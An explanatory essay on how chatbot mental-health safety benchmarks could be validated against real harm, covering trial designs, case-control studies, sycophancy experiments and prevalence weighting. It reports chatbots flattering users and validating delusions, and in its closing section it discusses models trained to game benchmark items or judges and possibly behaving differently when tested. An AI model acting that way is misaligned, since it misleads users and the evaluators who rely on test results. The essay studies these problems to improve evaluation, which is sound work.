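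Drug regulators accept some surrogate markers without strong published evidence that they predict clinical outcomes. Emory University describes research on 37 surrogate markers that the US Food and Drug Administration lists as possible grounds for approving drugs for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, the researchers found no published meta-analysis of whether the marker was related to any clinical outcome. Approving drugs this way can give patients earlier access to treatments that work. But it also means that medicine is more useful as a source of methods for validating chatbot benchmarks than as evidence that regulators insist on validation.

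### Applying these methods to chatbots

Researchers could study chatbots much as the crash studies examined cars, by counting deaths per person who talked to a chatbot during a crisis, including the many people who survived. Teoh and Lund could count deaths per crash because American records of both fatal and ordinary crashes contain a vehicle identification number, which shows the exact model. Death records don't routinely show which chatbot someone used, and companies publish little about their users in crisis.

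Cars also change less often than chatbots. A 2008 Ford Taurus keeps much the same structure for years, so researchers can add up its crashes over a decade, whereas a chatbot can change every month.

Frequent changes would matter less for the most popular chatbots, though, if good records existed. A version with 900 million users accumulates 75 million user-years in a month, more than all the vehicle-years in Teoh and Lund's study. Short-lived versions are a bigger problem for small companion apps and for harm that develops slowly.

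A company could apply trial-level validation to its chatbot by counting each update as a treatment. It would randomly give some users the new version, then compare the change in benchmark score with the change in harm. After enough updates, it could fit a line like the one for melanoma. Random assignment would avoid the confounding in comparisons of ChatGPT and Character.AI. Each update would add a data point, so this method could also provide more data points than comparing popular chatbots, though a line fitted to one company's updates might not hold for another's.

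Companies already run experiments of this kind. OpenAI, for example, A/B tested its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it has published no data from that test on harm to users.

A chatbot trial that measured deaths would need far more people than CAST, because deaths are much rarer among chatbot users than among heart patients. If 10 in every 100,000 users of the old version of a chatbot died by suicide in a year and the new version halved that number, a trial would need about 470,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new version prevented only a quarter of the deaths, the trial would need about 2.2 million in each group. The largest companies have enough users for this, but they would also have to find out which users had died.

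## What a benchmark needs before its correlation with harm means much

Almost nobody who builds a chatbot benchmark can run a trial with hundreds of thousands of users in each group. Researchers can still do a lot to make a correlation between scores and harm more informative, but they have to do most of it before they calculate the correlation.

### Eight requirements

1. State which harm the score should predict, in whom, and what decision it should inform. Otherwise someone can try deaths, lawsuits and complaints in turn and report whichever fits best. Only 34% of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed explicitly specify the risks they cover.
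2. Show that the scores are reliable and give intervals for them, so that nobody mistakes noise for a difference between chatbots. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but usually only in a disclaimer.
3. Test the product people use, and record the version, date and settings. This prevents a comparison between one version's score and another version's victims.
4. Define the harm outcomes independently of the benchmark. People who don't know the scores should decide which cases count, and they should exclude reports of tests. Otherwise the benchmark may end up predicting other tests.
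5. Count exposure, preferably as the number of users in crisis. Without it, a popular chatbot will look dangerous.
6. Choose the chatbots by a rule, such as the 30 with the most users in a given month, whether or not anyone has linked them to a death. This prevents the correlation that arises when researchers pick notorious chatbots and add a few with good reputations.
7. Publish the forecasts and the planned analysis before looking at the outcomes. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, which is why outsiders can see that its forecasts didn't clearly beat an assumption of no change.
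8. Check the forecasts on chatbots that played no part in building the benchmark, ideally from other developers. A test designed around ChatGPT's failures may predict little about a companion app.

None of the mental-health benchmarks discussed so far meets all eight requirements, since none has outcome data. The fourth and fifth requirements are the hardest to meet, because companies and health services hold the information. These two also matter most. Researchers can calculate a missing interval later, but no analysis can recover the number of people in crisis who used a chatbot if nobody counted them.

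### Studies within a single product

Even a study that met every requirement would have little statistical power with only five or ten chatbots. Other designs avoid this problem by comparing versions of one product or comparing its users.

The easiest is to compare harm before and after a company changes its model. In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a trend to the period before the change and look for a break:

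$$\text{harm}_t = a + b\,t + c\,A_t + d\,A_t\,(t-t_0)$$

Here t₀ is the date of the change, and A is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The jump on that date is c, and the change in slope is d. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applied this method to a Reddit community for people with AI partners, to see how the mood and topics of posts changed when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A study of harm would need an outcome such as weekly hospital admissions among the product's users.

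An interrupted time series can't separate the effects of changes that happen together. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came out in April 2025, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in the same month. If more users became delusional that spring, either change could be the cause. Two months later, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, and made ChatGPT's voice more expressive. News coverage can also raise the number of reported cases, and harm that takes months to develop won't rise on the release date.

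A staggered rollout, in which some users get the new version earlier than others, deals with much of this. Suppose crisis admissions fall from 10 to 9 per 100,000 users in the updated group and rise from 10 to 12 in the group still waiting. A before-and-after comparison of the updated group alone would give an estimate of 1 admission prevented per 100,000 users. Subtracting the change in the waiting group gives (9 - 10) - (12 - 10) = -3, or 3 admissions prevented per 100,000. The company has to record who had which version, and somebody has to track admissions in both groups.

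This calculation assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the update. That may be false if paying subscribers get the update first, but random assignment would make it a fair assumption.

Outside researchers can also find comparison groups without a company's help, though usually for a different question. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) followed Reddit users for a year before and a year after they first engaged with companion chatbots. It compared them with about 13,000 users of general chatbots, 13,000 users of voice assistants and 17,000 people with no sign of using either. This comparison estimates the effect of starting to use a companion chatbot, not the effect of getting better replies from one. It could also mislead if people turn to companions just after a breakup, because the other groups wouldn't have just been through one.

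A case-control study starts with people who came to harm and compares their conversations with those of similar people who didn't. Suppose researchers obtain the chats of 200 people who attempted suicide and of 400 others who wrote about suicide but made no attempt. A judge model that doesn't know who is who finds a seriously bad reply in 60 of the 200 histories and in 60 of the 400. The odds ratio is then:

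$$\frac{60/140}{60/340} = 2.4$$

The study would use a sample of 600 people instead of five chatbots to test whether the replies a benchmark marks down are more common before a suicide attempt. If attempts are rare among people who write about suicide, those who got a bad reply had roughly 2.4 times the risk (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7).

The main danger is that people in the worst state may get the worst replies, perhaps because they write more and so give the chatbot more chances to fail. Matching people on how much they wrote and how severe their earlier messages were would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

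A comparison group is essential. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* collected 185 reports, and in almost half of them the chatbot had validated the person's delusions. Without chats from similar people who stayed well, nobody can tell whether that rate is unusually high.

### The sycophancy experiments

Researchers can also run randomised experiments on proximal effects, which are early changes in what people think or intend that might lead to harm later. These experiments need far fewer people than a trial that uses deaths as its outcome.

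*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with something close to a benchmark, a measure of how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. When readers of a forum post had judged its writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such endorsement affects people.

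In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for a randomly chosen half, and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the rest.

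In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. All three used seven-point scales, and the differences below are the effect of the sycophantic version:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | -1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | -1.04 |
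| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | -0.49 (-0.75 to -0.22) |

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the chatbot's stance must have caused these differences. It's less clear how much of the difference comes from flattery. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot told to find someone's behaviour morally unacceptable will probably make that person feel less in the right, so part of the difference may come from criticism.

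Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, added the missing no-chatbot comparison. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot or an extra-sycophantic one, or had no chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The extra-sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot (p = 0.34).

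The two sets of results are compatible, since in both, more sycophancy left people closer to the view they started with. Whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot may depend on the subject. It can add useful facts to an investment decision, but in a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected AI advice to drive people further apart. This is a concern for any benchmark that relies on expert opinion about which replies are harmful.

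These experiments measured judgments and intentions within minutes of a chat, in people who weren't in crisis. Nobody checked whether the participants in the live chat later apologised. The experiments also compared settings of a model rather than different products. They are therefore evidence that sycophancy affects people, but much weaker evidence that any particular sycophancy benchmark ranks chatbots correctly.

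To test a benchmark, researchers could randomly assign people to 20 or 30 models with different scores and check whether the effects on people correlate with the scores. Conlon and Schwardmann took a small step in this direction. Across their 30 tasks, people's choices converged less in tasks where the chatbot's first reply was more supportive.

### Linking transcripts to health records

Morrin and colleagues want to connect such short-term effects with what happens to people later. Right after a conversation, researchers would ask people how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to keep chatting. They would then look at sleep that night and later behaviour. For serious harm, they would rely on clinicians' reports and donated transcripts linked to health records. Some participants could also join supervised experiments with different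 levels of sycophancy or different ways of ending a conversation.

Part of this is already feasible. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT histories and depression questionnaires from 766 people. ChatGPT seemed to agree uncritically a little more often with the 195 participants who had at least moderate symptoms, but the difference was not robust once the researchers adjusted for topic, model, date and personal characteristics. Depressed users had more of the kinds of conversations in which ChatGPT tends to be agreeable, and a simple comparison could have mistaken this for an effect of agreeable replies on depression.

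The questionnaire covered only the two weeks before the survey, so the study can't show whether a participant's symptoms came before or after the conversations. Researchers would need to measure people's health repeatedly to find out.

Guesses about people's health based on their messages also can't replace health data. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify participants with depression symptoms from language alone, 34% of those they flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants.

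Linking months of private conversation to medical records is a serious intrusion. Morrin and colleagues suggest using as little data as possible, storing names separately and allowing access only within secure research environments. But a long transcript can identify someone even without their name, and it may describe relatives who never agreed to take part.

WildChat, the public dataset that OpenAI used for some of its simulations, shows that anonymity is hard even without medical records. Its users had to agree twice before they could chat, and the researchers removed names and scrambled internet addresses. But Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *WildChat* that others might still be able to link conversations by the same user.

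Consent is hardest to obtain in the cases that matter most. Someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to consent, and relatives would have to decide for someone who has died. Leaving these people out would remove many of the worst outcomes from the data.

Consent can also bias the results. Suppose bad replies have no effect, but harmed people who received one are twice as likely to donate their chats as those who didn't, perhaps because they blame the chatbot. A case-control study would then give an odds ratio of 2 instead of 1. Researchers could at least show how large this bias might be by asking everyone admitted to certain hospitals for their chats and reporting how many refuse.

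### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

While such data are missing, Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper way to bring scores closer to real use. Benchmarks often give every category of request similar weight, although some requests are far more common than others. The proposed correction is:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and prevalence from WildChat. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the calculation gives:

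| Category | Requests not refused | Share of WildChat messages | Estimated bad replies per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The main table in Yu and colleagues' paper has the prevalences right but swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content. This makes bad replies about violence look ten times as common as those about sexual content, when the reverse is true. The appendix has the correct figures.

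Haiku failed about nine times as often on sexual requests as on self-harm requests, but with the weighting, the estimated number of bad replies is about 1,000 times as high for sexual requests.

Yu and colleagues say that the method preserves the ranking of models, which is true within each category but not when the categories are added up. On their figures, Claude 3 Opus would give about 2,000 bad replies per 100,000 messages in total and the smaller Llama 3 8B about 1,370, so Llama would seem safer. Yet Llama failed 10% of the self-harm requests and Opus only 2.2%. Sexual content is so common in WildChat that it outweighs all the other categories in the total.

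The prevalences are also uncertain, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. WildChat's users were anonymous, and many probably found it through links on Reddit, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things they couldn't write elsewhere. The figures also depend on the software that detects harmful content. One program flagged 8.1% of users' messages and another flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both.

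A person who writes to a chatbot about self-harm may be asking for instructions, which the chatbot should refuse to give, or saying that they want to die, which calls for support. Multiplying the share of all such messages by the failure rate on harmful requests counts both kinds as harmful requests.

Even with perfect inputs, the formula would give only the frequency of bad replies, because it leaves out how often a bad reply injures someone. Nobody knows those injury rates, but if one in 1,000 bad self-harm replies led to an injury and one in 10 million bad sexual replies did, the self-harm replies would cause about ten times as many injuries despite being 1,000 times rarer.

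Yu and colleagues estimated a comparable step for copyright. They divided about 3,900 American copyright lawsuits a year by roughly 2 million takedown notices, which suggests that about 0.2% of alleged infringements end up in court. Researchers would need the linked health records to make even a rough estimate of how often a bad reply is followed by a suicide attempt.

### Acting before the outcome data arrive

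Regulators and companies have to make decisions before these studies exist, and people may die while they wait for outcome data. Suppose a rule that chatbots must pass a certain benchmark would prevent 100 deaths a year if the benchmark tracks harm, and would cause 20 if it doesn't. The rule would save lives on average if the chance that the benchmark tracks harm were more than one in six.

This is a good argument for acting on weak evidence when mistakes do little harm. But the 20 deaths are as much a guess as the 100, and doctors could have made the same argument for the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but turned out to kill patients.

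A safety benchmark could cause harm by rewarding chatbots for ending difficult conversations. Morrin and colleagues point out that psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and that a sudden disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt the help a caller is getting. This is a reason to check whether chatbot refusals are harmful, though they don't claim it proves that.

How regulators should respond depends on the behaviour. They can immediately forbid chatbots from encouraging suicide, because such encouragement has no plausible benefit to weigh against the risk. A bad score on a test for this behaviour is also a good reason to investigate a product, though a good score isn't a reason to call it safe.

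If a change could plausibly do harm, such as ending conversations or refusing to write sad fiction, a company could first introduce it for a random half of its users. This would delay any benefit for the other half, but it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether to keep the change.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. Caution is reasonable, but the failure rate isn't a lower bound, because a chatbot can fail more often on a benchmark than in real use. Ash, the mental-health chatbot, failed far more often on difficult test prompts than in ordinary conversations. Without outcome data, nobody can say how large the margin should be.

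### Training toward the test

Developers probably need some outside pressure, at least to reduce sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. People may enjoy roughly the amount of agreement they already get, in which case competition wouldn't make chatbots less sycophantic, or much more so.

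A benchmark that regulators or customers care about would change these incentives, but developers would then train their models to do well on it. Suppose two chatbots each fail 20% of a benchmark's items and 20% of real crisis conversations, and both companies try to improve:

| | Benchmark failures | Failures in real crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Both chatbots before | 20% | 20% |
| First chatbot, trained on the benchmark's items | 2% | 12% |
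| Second chatbot, improved more generally | 10% | 10% |

Users of both chatbots are better off, so the benchmark has done some good. But the first chatbot now looks five times as safe as the second, although it fails more often in real use. Anyone who relied on the old relation between scores and failures would also expect the first chatbot's failures to have fallen by 90%, but they fell by only 40%.

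Morrin and colleagues warn that chatbots may learn a benchmark's fixed prompts in training, and Yu and colleagues found that 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed data. Keeping the items secret and replacing them regularly would help. Testers could also compare a chatbot's results on old and new items. If it failed 2% of the old items and 12% of the new ones, that would suggest it had learned the old ones in training. Simulations built from recent conversations, like OpenAI's, are also hard to memorise.

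New test items don't help if a chatbot has learned what the judge model rewards. A chatbot that suggests a crisis line in reply to every sad message might pass any number of new items without helping anyone more than before. Only data on what happens to users would reveal this, so researchers would have to repeat the validation as chatbots change.

Crash ratings faced the same pressure and still predicted deaths while carmakers were rapidly improving their results. But a car keeps its stronger side in every crash, whereas a chatbot may behave differently when it detects a test.
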